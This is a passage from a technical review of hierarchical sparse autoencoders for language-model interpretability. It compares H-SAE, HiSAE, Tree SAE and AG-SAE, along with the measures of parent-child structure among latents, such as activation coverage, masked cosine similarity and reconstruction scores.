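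Muchane and colleagues also tested for duplicate latents across languages. A flat SAE may learn one latent for a full stop in English and another for a full stop in French, even though the language model represents much of the two languages in the same way. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens into French, Spanish and German. They listed the eight most active latents on the last token of each version, compared the lists for two versions of a passage, and counted the latents that appeared in only one. The count runs from 0, when the lists are identical, to 16, when they share no latents.

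| Language pair | H-SAE | Flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English–French | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| English–Spanish | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| English–German | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| French–Spanish | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| French–German | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Spanish–German | 7.5 | 9.3 |

H-SAE shares more latents than the flat SAE on all six language pairs, by a modest 0.7 to 0.9 of a latent. Since each shared latent lowers the count by two, the English and French lists share 3.8 latents out of eight in H-SAE and 3.1 in the flat SAE.

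The cause of this result is less clear. A parent that covers full stops in every language, with children for the individual languages, would produce it, but so would vaguer latents. In the extreme case, eight latents that fired strongly on everything would get a perfect score of 0. Translation also changes word order, so the last tokens of two versions don't always mean the same thing, and some of the difference in both columns doesn't come from duplicate latents.

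### What the children represent

The examples that Muchane and colleagues show are often easy to interpret. One parent for marriage has children for divorce and engagement, and a parent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a child for Stanford. The parent for airports described earlier comes from another H-SAE. For a passage that mentions Nielsen, which measures television audiences, an H-SAE with about 8,000 parents used a parent for ratings. Its children cover demographics, particular ratings agencies and media such as television episodes. The flat SAE of the same top-level width had only a general latent for ratings and rankings, which seemed to have lost some of its cases to a separate latent for university rankings.

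Only some of these children are special cases of their parents. A corgi is a kind of dog, but divorce is the end of a marriage and Stanford is a place in the Bay Area. Some links are based on sound rather than meaning. On a token from the name of the Smurfs' creator, H-SAE used a parent for words that sound like "pay" and a child for the token "Pey". It seems more accurate to describe a child as something that varies when its parent is present than as a subtype. The architecture doesn't require subtypes, because any child that reduces the error left by its parent is useful.

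Muchane and colleagues also selected the layer-20 examples, showing only cases in which the child is strongly active, for clarity. They published hundreds more in a notebook, but did not report how often a strongly active child makes sense or how often any child is strongly active.

Muchane and colleagues say that most children in their small models, trained on Gemma's vocabulary vectors, are not highly active, and that they saw similar behaviour at layer 20. For the word "Chicago", one of the most active parents stood for cities and had a value of 0.41. Its chosen child responded most to "Madrid", "Barcelona" and "Tucson", and had a value of about 0.001. A value that small does not harm the reconstruction, but someone who looked at which children were active without checking their values would classify Chicago as a Spanish city. The same word also activated a parent for US states, whose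 child was strongly active and fit the word, since it stood for Midwestern states.

If most of the 32 active children have activations close to zero, H-SAE effectively uses far fewer than 64 latents, which weakens the objection to the reconstruction result. But children that contribute almost nothing can't explain a dramatic improvement. A histogram of child activations at layer 20 would show whether most of them are close to zero.

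Grandien and colleagues found much worse results for the children in image models. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, and H-SAE's latents scored about the same as random images. The parents were usually more specific than their children, although in a hierarchy the children should be more specific. One parent represented living rooms and kitchens, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most strongly activated one child had nothing visible in common.

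Another of their measurements also suggests that H-SAE's latents are less coherent than the TopK SAE's. They averaged the image embeddings (the vectors that CLIP computes for whole images) over the 20 images that activate each latent most strongly, and compared the averages across latents. The typical similarity was 0.85 in H-SAE and 0.61 in the TopK SAE. Incoherent latents would produce high similarity, because averages of random sets of images are all close to the overall mean and therefore to one another.

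The small number of parents and the short training could also explain this. But the result shows that a gate guarantees only that parent and child fire together, so a child can satisfy the gate on every input and still be meaningless. Grandien and colleagues also found that the strengths of H-SAE's parents and children were poorly correlated, which they count as a soft form of absorption. That reading is debatable for H-SAE, because the design deliberately leaves the child's value independent of the parent's.

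### What the ablations cover

Muchane and colleagues ran their ablations on the vocabulary vectors because that dataset is small. They discarded rare and meaningless tokens, which left 186,032 of the 256,128 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. They then trained H-SAEs with 2,048 parents, 32 children per parent and five active parents per word.

Of the changes Muchane and colleagues tried, only leaving out the whitening step visibly harmed the latents. In unwhitened vectors, a few directions with large variance dominate the squared error, so an SAE can greatly reduce its loss without representing distinctions that matter for meaning. They suggest that replacing Euclidean distance in the reconstruction loss could greatly improve interpretability, but they didn't try this on layer 20. They also report no results for a flat SAE on the same vectors, so the need for whitening may have little to do with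 the hierarchy.

None of these runs removes the gate. A useful control would keep the parents, the children and the top-level reconstruction term, but let children fire without their parents. Without this control, it's hard to say how much of the lower absorption comes from the gate and how much from the loss.

### HiSAE: several children per parent

*Digging Deeper* uses HiSAE to find concepts that people can name. The model has 4,096 parents with 512 children each, about 2.1 million children in total. It keeps 32 parents per input and 16 children per parent, so up to 544 latents can be active. Each child encoder takes the full input rather than a compressed version as in H-SAE.

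The inputs come from an image classifier built on CLIP, rather than from the raw activations of a language model. The classifier first predicts named concepts, then uses them to predict the image's class.

1. Train the classifier with labels for broad concepts only, such as "contains fruit". It learns a vector, called a concept embedding, for each one.
2. Train HiSAE on those embeddings. Its parents are candidates for narrower concepts such as "apple", and their children for still narrower ones such as "red apple".
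3. Use the latents' activations as labels to train a new classifier that predicts concepts at every level.

*Digging Deeper* checks the discovered concepts against human labels that the first classifier never saw. It measures the match with ROC-AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 across five image datasets. An earlier method, which uses a flat SAE and finds only one level of narrower concepts, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 on the same datasets. The new method fell furthest behind on photographs of animals, with 0.85 against the earlier method's 0.88.

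Only one dataset, a set of computer-generated kitchen scenes, has labels for the children. There the children were about as accurate as the parents, averaging 0.79 against 0.80. But the children's score covers only 13 varieties of apple, potato and pepper. The averages also leave out failures, because the evaluation picks the best-matching latent for each human label and counts it only if its ROC-AUC is above 0.7. Most of the 13 varieties had a match in every run, but the averages don't measure the many latents that matched no label.

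HiSAE's sparsity is also very loose. The concept embeddings have only 16 dimensions, so 16 independent directions are enough to write any of them exactly. The 32 active parents alone are twice that number, and up to 544 latents can be active in total, so accurate reconstruction puts very little pressure on any of them to be meaningful.

A person can correct a concept that the new classifier got wrong, and the classifier then recomputes its answer. Correcting the discovered concepts often raised accuracy, but some corrections had no effect and others lowered it, particularly on the kitchen scenes. *Digging Deeper* suggests that errors or biases in the labels HiSAE produced may be the cause. Overall accuracy on the kitchen scenes was 58%, compared with 57% for the earlier method and 63% for a classifier without concepts.

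These results are encouraging for using gated children to refine an already labelled concept. They don't show whether several children per parent work better than one, because *Digging Deeper* did not train a version with H-SAE's limit of one. The paper also reports no reconstruction or absorption scores for HiSAE, so it provides no evidence for or against H-SAE's claims about language models.

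## What makes one latent the parent of another?

Grandien and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for a meaningful feature hierarchy, so it's hard to say whether a design's hierarchy exists in the language model or is only a set of links between latents. Cao and colleagues, who built Tree SAE, propose two conditions for a parent–child pair, one on when the two latents fire and the other on the directions they add to the reconstruction.

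### Activation coverage

A corgi is always a dog, so a "dog" latent should fire whenever a "corgi" latent does. Activation coverage measures how often this holds:

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } f_p > 0 \text{ and } f_c > 0}{\text{number of tokens with } f_c > 0},$$

where $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the values of the possible parent and child. If "dog" fires on 100 tokens and "corgi" on 20 of them, "dog" has a coverage of 20/20 = 1 over "corgi". The other way round, the coverage is only 20/100 = 0.2, which shows that "dog" is the broader of the two. Two latents that both meant "dog" would have high coverage in both directions.

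*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used the same ratio, which it calls necessity, to link latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. A latent for Estonia had two latents in the layer below with a necessity of at least 0.999, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for place names. Coverage can therefore give a latent several parents, and a tree needs another rule to choose between them. Balcells and colleagues also warn that a link may be accidental if the two latents fire together on fewer than about ten tokens.

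In a flat SAE, coverage can also miss real parent-child pairs. Under full absorption, the "dog" latent doesn't fire on corgi tokens, so its coverage of "corgi" is zero even though corgis are dogs.

### Masked cosine similarity

Researchers usually search for pairs with a related measure, masked cosine similarity. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Monosemanticity* to trace how latents split as the dictionary grows. They compute the cosine similarity between two latents' values on the tokens where one fires, then repeat this on the tokens where the other fires. They link the latents if the larger result is above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to draw. The links did not form a tree, because latents merged as well as split between one dictionary and the next.

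Taking the larger result loses the direction of the link. Bussmann and colleagues therefore use only the tokens on which the child fires:

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\, f_c > 0} f_p\, f_c}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c > 0} f_p^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c > 0} f_c^2}}.$$

They multiply this by the child's largest activation divided by the parent's, to give less weight to latents that hardly fire, and they raise the threshold to 0.6. If a latent has several possible parents, they keep only the best match so they can draw a tree. They present these trees as a way to explore small groups of latents and warn against reading them as the full structure.

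Cosine similarity ignores scale, so weak activations can produce a high score. Suppose a latent for time words has a value of 0.1 on each of 20 tokens where a latent for politics has a value of 5. Their masked cosine similarity is 1. Multiplying by the ratio of largest activations doesn't reliably fix this, because the ratio ignores how strongly the parent fires on the child's tokens. If the time latent reaches 10 elsewhere, the ratio halves the scores of both the politics latent and a real child that also peaks at 5, such as "Monday".

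Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the measure, with or without the ratio, and with actual values or with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The version with ones and zeros and no ratio worked best, judged by how many pairs passed their own test of hierarchy, described below. The version with actual values and the ratio worked worst. The best version is coverage in another form. If the child fires on $n$ tokens and the parent fires on a share $s$ of them, the cosine similarity is

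$$\frac{sn}{\sqrt{sn}\,\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{s},$$

so it ranks possible pairs exactly as coverage does.

### Unrelated latents with perfect coverage

High coverage can link unrelated latents. In one Tree SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that latent 3098 fires on 20% of tokens but has no discernible meaning. Its decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. Most of its candidate children had perfect coverage, though they shared no meaning with it.

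Latents like this are common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found pairs of latents in Gemma 2 2B that point in opposite directions along the first principal component. Changing the SAE's width or L0 did not remove them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this component to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These values depend little on what the text says, which may be why the latents are hard to interpret. In the middle of GPT-2, the first principal component accounts for about 97% of the variance.

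Excluding every latent that fires often would be too crude. Sun and colleagues also found frequent latents that track the position in a sentence or paragraph, the next token's first letter, or whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. A part-of-speech latent could be a legitimate, though very general, parent.

The problem can also arise with a parent that doesn't fire often. Latent 1343 in another Tree SAE fires mainly on time words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Judged by coverage, it has at least three children. Two of them, 7487 ("Monday") and 12625, represent narrower kinds of time expression. The other, 15275, fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", and the time latent also fires on these, but only weakly. Counting the parent as active only above some minimum value might remove this pair, but the result would then depend on the minimum.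 Balcells and colleagues call the choice of such thresholds crucial.

### Why a gate guarantees perfect coverage

Both examples come from gated SAEs, in which the coverage of a gated pair is always 1. Coverage would be perfect even if a researcher assigned children to parents at random before training the network. The same applies to H-SAE. High coverage therefore isn't evidence that a gated model has found a real hierarchy.

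The gate may also have produced the strange pairs. Cao and colleagues attribute the first case to how often latent 3098 fires, but a latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of another latent's firings. If training had placed the other latents under 3098, the gate would let them fire only when 3098 fired, so 3098 would cover all their firings. Likewise, if the political latent sat under the time latent, it could fire on political words only if the time latent fired at least weakly on them too. Cao and colleagues don't report whether these were gated pairs, though they acknowledge that some of Tree SAE's assigned pairs are unrelated.

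There is less evidence from SAEs without a gate. In a nested-prefix SAE, Cao and colleagues found an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98, although their text and caption differ on which of two latents was the unrelated child. In a plain TopK SAE, they show a parent with five related children, each with coverage above 0.98.

For gated models, measuring coverage with the child's value before the gate would be more informative. If the encoder often detects the child's concept while the parent is inactive, the gate is suppressing a useful latent and the link is probably wrong. Coverage close to 1 would mean that the gate rarely suppresses a child activation.

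### The reconstruction condition

The second condition is about directions. Cao and colleagues define a reconstruction score for a possible parent and child,

$$S = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big),$$

where $d_{\text{child}}$ and $d_{\text{parent}}$ are the two decoder directions and $d^*$ is the true direction of the child's concept, all of length one. The score is high only if both latents help to build the child's concept.

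This fits the geometry behind H-SAE. If "dog" is $(1,0,0)$ and the additional corgi part is $(0,1,0)$, the full corgi concept points along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Its dot product with each is 0.71, so $S = 0.71$. If the supposed parent is instead "tax law", at $(0,0,1)$, then $S = 0$. A perpendicular parent and child can't score higher than 0.71.

Comparing the two decoder directions wouldn't work, because a real parent and child can be perpendicular. Among pairs with perfect coverage, Cao and colleagues found a typical dot product between the two directions of only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses perpendicularity between concepts on different levels as its criterion for a hierarchy. This criterion can't identify the parent, because unrelated concepts such as "tax law" and "corgi" are perpendicular too.

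The child's encoder direction cannot replace $d^*$ either. Cao and colleagues show that, in a simplified model with two latents, training moves the encoder direction to approximately $d_{\text{child}} - k\,d_{\text{parent}}$, where $k$ is the small dot product between the two decoder directions. Its dot product with $d_{\text{parent}}$ is then $k - k = 0$, even when the parent is correct.

They therefore estimate $d^*$, the concept's direction, as the weight vector of a linear probe trained to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. The probe directions reveal both misleading parents. For the ten latents that 3098 covers best, its decoder direction ranks only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600 by similarity to the probe. The time latent is among the closest matches to the probes for its two time-related children, but is much less similar to the probe for the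 political latent.

However, a probe may underestimate a correct parent because it learns only what distinguishes a concept, not everything the concept contains. In the example, corgi tokens are at $(1,1,0)$, other dogs at $(1,0,0)$ and everything else at the origin. The classifier with the widest margin between corgis and the rest uses only the second coordinate, so its direction is $(0,1,0)$ and the correct parent "dog" gets a score of 0. The time latent's results show that real probes can retain some of the parent's direction, but the similarities may be small. Chanin and colleagues found that an absorbing latent typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe for the letter it had absorbed. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a fixed threshold for $S$ would be hard to set.

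### What direction alone can't tell

A search by direction alone can also choose the wrong parent. For the "Monday" latent, the time latent is only the third closest match to the probe. The second closest is latent 4002, which fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes. It probably ranks high because "Monday" starts with "Mon". Cao and colleagues conclude that a parent must also satisfy coverage, to ensure that it is general enough. But they don't report how often latent 4002 fires when the "Monday" latent does. If it usually fires on the same "Mon" tokens, it would satisfy both conditions.

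Duplicates are another problem. If two latents have the same direction as the concept, then $S = 1$, higher than any perpendicular parent and child can reach. Coverage doesn't exclude duplicates, because each fires whenever the other does, but requiring low coverage in the opposite direction would exclude them. The small dot products that Cao and colleagues measured suggest duplicates are uncommon among their pairs.

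Both conditions can also hold under absorption. Suppose "corgi" has absorbed the whole dog direction, so its decoder direction is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The dot products with $d^*$ are now 1 for the child and 0.71 for the parent, and $S$ is still 0.71. In a flat SAE, coverage would reveal the problem because "dog" would not fire on corgis, but in a gated SAE, "dog" could fire very weakly and coverage would still be perfect. Comparing how strongly the two latents fire would reveal the absorption.

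A pair can also satisfy both conditions without being a category and one of its members. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* argues that concept geometry comes from word co-occurrence. If so, directions can align merely because two concepts share contexts. H-SAE's pair of the Bay Area and Stanford could satisfy both conditions for that reason.

### Testing for both conditions

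Cao and colleagues combine coverage and direction in a test that they use to compare SAE designs:

1. Sample 100 possible parents from the half of the latents that fire most often, since these are more likely to have children.
2. Find children for each parent by masked cosine similarity. For a Tree SAE, also take the children that training assigned to it, with the same number from each method.
3. Train a probe for each child.
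4. Pass the pair if both decoder directions are among the five in the whole dictionary that are most similar to the probe.

The score is the share of pairs that pass. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, a random direction has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in the top five, so a pass is good evidence that the parent and child directions are related. A failure is weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because if ten latents represent dogs, breeds and pets, a correct parent could easily rank sixth.

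The cut-off of five is arbitrary, and Cao and colleagues don't report results for any other. They keep it the same for dictionaries of about 6,000 and 49,000 latents. The test is probably harder in a larger dictionary, because there are more latents that are closely related and could fill the five places.

An SAE's score also depends on how many children are taken for each parent. When Cao and colleagues took the 20 latents with the highest coverage for each parent in TopK SAEs, higher-ranked pairs passed more often, so taking more children would lower the score. For a Tree SAE, the tree determines how many children they take, but they don't specify the number for the other designs in the main comparison.

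The comparison may also favour Tree SAE. The same group devised the test and the architecture, and Tree SAE's loss is meant to produce pairs that satisfy the reconstruction condition. They also chose the version of masked cosine similarity by its results on Tree SAEs alone, then used it for every design. Another version might have found better pairs for the other designs. Comparing the pairs with human labels, such as WordNet categories, would be a more independent check.

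Retraining each SAE from a different random starting point would also help, by showing which parent-child pairs return. In GPT-2 and four other models, Delisle and Tan found that only about half to three-fifths of latents had a close match in a second training run. A pair can return only if both its latents do. If latents returned independently of each other, both would return in only about a quarter to two-fifths of pairs, although real parents and children may tend to return together.

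## How can training decide which latent is whose parent?

H-SAE fixes every child's parent before training, whereas Tree SAE starts with a provisional tree and revises it several times during training. Parents in Tree SAE can therefore have different numbers of children.

### Levels, parents and the root

Cao and colleagues divide a Tree SAE's latents into levels, which are unrelated to the language model's layers. Their four-level SAEs for GPT-2 small have 1,536 latents in the first level, followed by 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752. For each level, an allocation vector lists the parent of every latent. The parent can be in any earlier level, so a latent in the fourth level can have a parent in the first.

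An imaginary root sits above the first level and always counts as active. It is the parent of every first-level latent and of any later latent that has no real parent. These latents have no gate, so they can fire as freely as latents in a flat SAE.

For each input, the forward pass has four steps.

1. The encoder scores all the latents.
2. Each level keeps a fixed number of its highest scores. In the sparsest four-level SAE, with 32 places in total, the levels keep 21, 5, 4 and 2.
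3. Starting from the first level, the network checks the parent of each remaining latent and sets the latent to zero if the parent is inactive.
4. The decoder adds up the contributions of the latents that are still active.

Cao and colleagues chose the numbers in step 2 by training nested-prefix SAEs of the same shape and copying the average number of active latents in each part.

Applying the gate after selection wastes places. A child can take one of the few places in its level and then drop to zero because its parent is inactive, and no other latent fills the gap. Shen and colleagues trained a Tree SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 50 places, but its actual L0 was only 40.84. The gate can't block any of the 34 latents selected in the first level, so it blocked roughly 9 of the 16 selected in the later levels.

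This suggests that some links may be wrong, because the children's encoders often responded while the parent was off. But some of those parents may have had a positive score and narrowly missed being selected in their own level, so wrong links aren't the only possible cause.

### One reconstruction for each level

Let $\hat{x}_t$ be the total contribution of level $t$. The main part of the training loss is

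$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\|x-\sum_{t=1}^{l}\hat{x}_t\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the number of levels. This is the nested-prefix loss, with each level extending the prefix.

Suppose that "animal", "dog" and "corgi" are in successive levels, with perpendicular directions of length one, and that a corgi token is at $(1,1,1)$. If all three latents fire correctly, the three reconstructions have errors of 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 3. If "animal" does not fire and "corgi" also includes the animal direction, the errors in a nested-prefix SAE are 3, 2 and 0, for a total of 5. In a Tree SAE, "dog" and "corgi" cannot fire without "animal", so all three errors are 3 and the total is 9.

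Absorption thus raises the loss even without the gate, and the gate adds to that increase. But gradient descent can't respond directly to the added increase, because a small change to an inactive latent's weights doesn't open the gate.

Each reconstruction has equal weight. Bussmann and colleagues tested this choice in nested-prefix training with a version that weights each prefix by the number of latents it adds, which favours the full dictionary. This improved the language model's prediction loss but worsened absorption. H-SAE's low weight on its parents-only reconstruction may likewise have reduced its protection against absorption.

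### Does the loss produce related parents?

Cao and colleagues argue that the gate and this loss together push a parent and child to satisfy the reconstruction condition. Their Proposition 1 covers only two latents, a parent and its child, and an input that contains only the child's concept. It assumes that both latents fire, that all directions have length one and that the two decoder directions are almost perpendicular.

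Let $S_p$ be the dot product of the parent's decoder direction with the concept's direction, and $S_c$ the same for the child. If each latent takes its best value, the parent alone leaves an error of about $1 - S_p^2$, and the two together leave $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$. An ordinary SAE minimises only the second error, while Tree SAE minimises the sum of both errors, $2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$.

| How the latents share the concept | $S_p$ | $S_c$ | Ordinary loss | Tree SAE loss |
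|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child only, with an unrelated parent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is zero in every row, so it does not prevent a child from having an unrelated parent, whereas Tree SAE's loss penalises such a pairing. Cao and colleagues conclude that training produces either a pair that satisfies the reconstruction condition or a parent that learns the child's concept directly.

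In Cao and colleagues' simplified setting, however, the loss is lowest when the parent learns the whole concept. The child then contributes nothing, and the pair fails the reconstruction condition. Their plot of the loss makes related pairs look better than they are, because it includes points where $S_p$ and $S_c$ are both close to 1. This is impossible for two perpendicular directions, since $S_p^2 + S_c^2$ can't exceed 1.

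A parent with several children is less likely to take over any one of them. Suppose corgi tokens are at $(1,1,0)$ and greyhound tokens, equally common, are at $(1,0,1)$. The parent direction that best reconstructs both is $(2,1,1)/\sqrt{6}$, which has a dot product of 0.87 with each breed's direction. The "corgi" child is left with the direction $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, whose dot product with the corgi direction is 0.5. Both latents help build the concept, so the pair has a reconstruction score of 0.5. Proposition 1 leaves out this sharing, although the sharing is probably what makes the method work.

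The proposition also doesn't account for what else the parent has to reconstruct. In the two-latent setting, the parent's direction can move towards its child's concept. A real latent for time words has to reconstruct them on many tokens, so its direction stays in place even if one of its children responds to politics. The loss can't easily correct this kind of mismatch, so it matters which parent training assigns to each child.

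### Sharing out the children

Cao and colleagues base each parent's number of children on how much error occurs when the parent is active. A parent's capacity $C_p$ is the total training loss over all tokens on which it fires. If it has $k_p$ children, each child's payoff is $C_p/k_p$, a rough measure of how much the child will have to learn from. They allocate children to maximize the lowest payoff in the level, ignoring parents that have no children.

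The algorithm assigns children one at a time, each to the parent that would then have the highest payoff per child. Suppose "dog", "wine" and "chess" have capacities of 12, 6 and 2, and there are six children to assign. Each row below shows the payoff that one more child would bring.

| Child | Dog | Wine | Chess | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Dog |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | Dog (tie) |
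| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Wine |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Dog |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Dog (tie) |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 | Wine |

"Dog" ends up with four children, "wine" with two and "chess" with none, and the lowest payoff is 3. Moving one child from "wine" to "chess" would reduce the lowest payoff to 2. Many countries use the same arithmetic, known as the D'Hondt method, to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

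Cao and colleagues prove that this procedure is optimal. To give every child a payoff of at least $\tau$, a parent can have no more than $C_p/\tau$ children, rounded down. The target is therefore possible exactly when

$$\sum_p \left\lfloor \frac{C_p}{\tau} \right\rfloor \ge s ,$$

where $s$ is the number of children. For $\tau = 3$ the sum is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, just enough. For any higher target it is at most 4.

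Capacity is a crude guide to where children are useful because it counts all the reconstruction error on a token, including error unrelated to the parent's concept. If the average error is similar everywhere, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens has 200 times the capacity of one that fires on 0.1%, and it gets about 200 times as many children. The rule therefore tends to give more children to frequent but apparently meaningless latents like 3098. Counting only the error that a new child could plausibly remove would be a better measure, but harder to compute.

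Cao and colleagues require a parent to fire at least once per 50,000 tokens, because they found that rarer latents should not be split further. They set no upper limit.

### When a child moves

These numbers are only targets, because Cao and colleagues move only dead children. They place them under parents that have fewer live children than their target, filling the first suitable parent they find. They don't compare the child's direction with the parent's. Reallocation therefore determines how many children a parent has, but what those children represent comes from ordinary training.

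This makes sense for a dead child, which has no useful meaning to preserve. But a live child keeps its parent even if the link is wrong. If a latent for "Republican" fires often enough under a parent for time words, reallocation never moves it.

The first reallocation comes after 3,000 training steps, and the interval between reallocations then grows to a maximum of 10,000 steps. Halfway through training, at around 50,000 steps, Cao and colleagues move every child that is still dead to the root, where it can fire without a parent. They found that this improved reconstruction and reduced the number of dead latents.

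Moving children to the root saves those latents but gives up their place in the hierarchy. Cao and colleagues don't report how many latents end up there. The loss still offers some protection against absorption by these latents, but a reader can't learn from them which concepts belong together.

### Dead latents and a softer gate

Latents in the later levels have few chances to fire, even before the gate acts. In the sparsest four-level SAE, only 2 of the 10,752 latents in the last level can be active on a token, so each is selected about once in 5,400 tokens on average, compared with once in 73 in the first level.

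To test reallocation, Cao and colleagues trained this SAE with and without it. Without reallocation, 8% of the latents in level 3 were dead at the end of training. With it, the number of dead latents dropped steeply when children moved, and almost none were dead in any level from about 40,000 steps onwards. Level 2 had no dead latents at the end of either run, so reallocation helped there by making latents active sooner.

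Yet Cao and colleagues also say that Tree SAEs have many dead latents compared with other designs. A difference in training may explain this. Both runs in the test used the auxiliary loss against dead latents at every level. The SAEs in the main comparisons used it only at the first level, because this improved reconstruction, although it left more latents dead. The near-zero figure therefore doesn't apply to those SAEs. For other models, such as Gemma-2-2B, Cao and colleagues suggest a weaker auxiliary loss at every level.

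The test also doesn't measure whether the new parents were good. Any rule that moved dead children under frequently active parents would probably revive many of them. Comparing Tree SAE's rule with random reallocation, on both the quality of the parent-child links and the number of dead latents, would show what the capacity calculation adds.

Cao and colleagues doubt that a better allocation rule would solve the problem, so they suggest a soft gate. They didn't build one, but it could multiply the child's value by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the parent's score. A child whose parent was just below the cut-off could then still contribute a little, and both encoders would receive a training signal. But a child could again be active without its parent, so the gate would no longer rule out the kind of absorption in which the parent fails to activate.

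Shen and colleagues use a similar smooth function in their Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), but only to calculate the training loss, and the forward pass has no gate. This loss encourages parents to fire whenever their children do and gives a training signal even to a parent that is off.

### Concepts with more than one parent

Even with a better rule for moving children, each child would still have only one parent. If Tree SAE places "police dog" under "dog", the "police" latent can still fire on the same token, so reconstruction need not get worse. But someone exploring the tree from "police" would not find "police dog". The SAE could also learn a copy under each parent, though it would then use two latents that fire on the same tokens where one would be enough.

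Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across a series of ordinary SAEs, which had between 30 and 10,000 latents and were trained on a small language model of children's stories. The links often gave a latent several parents in the next smaller SAE.

AG-SAE lets a latent have several parents. Shen and colleagues found that 7,091 of its 30,720 latents had at least one parent. Of those, 1,670 (24%) had two or three, which is 5% of the whole dictionary. Among latents with parents, the share with two or three was 25% on biomedical text and 33% in a different language model, Qwen3.5-2B.

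One of these latents fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents respond to language about appellate courts, to forms of the word "appeal" (including non-legal uses) and to the parties in a lawsuit. In a sample of 4.9 million tokens, the child fired on 484. All three parents fired together on 442 of these and on only six other tokens. The child fired on just 38% of the tokens that activated the "appeal" parent, and on a smaller share for each of the other two.

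A latent with several parents may not be a separate concept in the language model. Bussmann and colleagues describe feature composition, in which an SAE learns one latent for "red triangle" instead of using "red" and "triangle" together, because this saves an active latent. The "red triangle" latent would then have two parents. The appellant latent fires almost exactly when its three parents do, as a composed latent would. Adding it reduces the reconstruction error on those tokens by about 6% of what the error would be with no reconstruction. So it isn't redundant, but this doesn't show that the language model treats "appellant" as more than a combination.

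### Choosing a whole set of parents

AG-SAE also differs from Tree SAE in that live latents can change parents. Shen and colleagues alternate between finding parents for the current latents and training the latents with those links in the loss, discarding the old links before each new search. About 18% of latents changed parents, were added or were removed in each of the first two rounds, and 3% in the last.

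The search evaluates a whole set of parents at once. For a child $c$ and a possible set $P$, it computes

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_c d_c-\sum_{p\in P} z_p d_p\big\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_c d_c\|_2^2}$$

over the tokens on which the child fires. The score is high if the parents' combined contribution resembles the child's. A set has to beat every smaller set within it, every alternative set of the same size, and the empty set, which scores 0. The parents must also fire together on enough of the child's tokens, and the child must reduce the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve.

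On one fixed dictionary, Shen and colleagues compared this search, which judges whole sets of parents, with choosing each parent separately. The share of multi-parent sets that still predicted the child reliably on new data was 66% with this search and 35% when parents were chosen separately.

However, the score favours children that repeat their parents' directions. Suppose "dog" and "corgi" are perpendicular and both have a value of 1 on corgi tokens. The squared distance between their contributions is 2, so "dog" scores $1 - 2 = -1$ as a parent, which is lower than the empty set's score. H-SAE is designed to produce this arrangement, but AG-SAE would not link the two latents. AG-SAE's count of multi-parent latents therefore covers only children that overlap with their parents, and the share with multiple parents could be quite different among children that don't.

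The same preference affects Shen and colleagues' test on artificial data, where they knew the correct links. The data had 24 concepts, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every set of parents. Tree SAE recovered two of the eight single-parent links and none of the two-parent sets, since a tree allows each latent only one parent. But related concepts in this data had correlated directions, which suits AG-SAE's score. Tree SAE also learned only 10 of the 24 concepts, so most of its links could not have been correct however it assigned parents.

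Giving each child in Tree SAE more parents would probably leave more latents dead. If the gate required all of a child's parents to be active, each extra parent could block the child on more tokens. In the appellant example, requiring one particular parent would block the child on 11 to 35 of its 484 tokens, depending on the parent, while requiring all three would block it on 42. A gate that opened when any parent was active would block the child on fewer tokens, but the child's activation would no longer imply that all its parents were active.

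## Can a feature tree be learned without a gate?

A gate guarantees that no child latent fires without its parent, but if the link between them is wrong, the gate also suppresses a useful latent. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) omits the gate. Its feature-forest SAE keeps a list of parents, as the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues does, but the list affects only training. In the trained network, a "corgi" latent can fire even when its parent "dog" does not.

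### Four complete dictionaries

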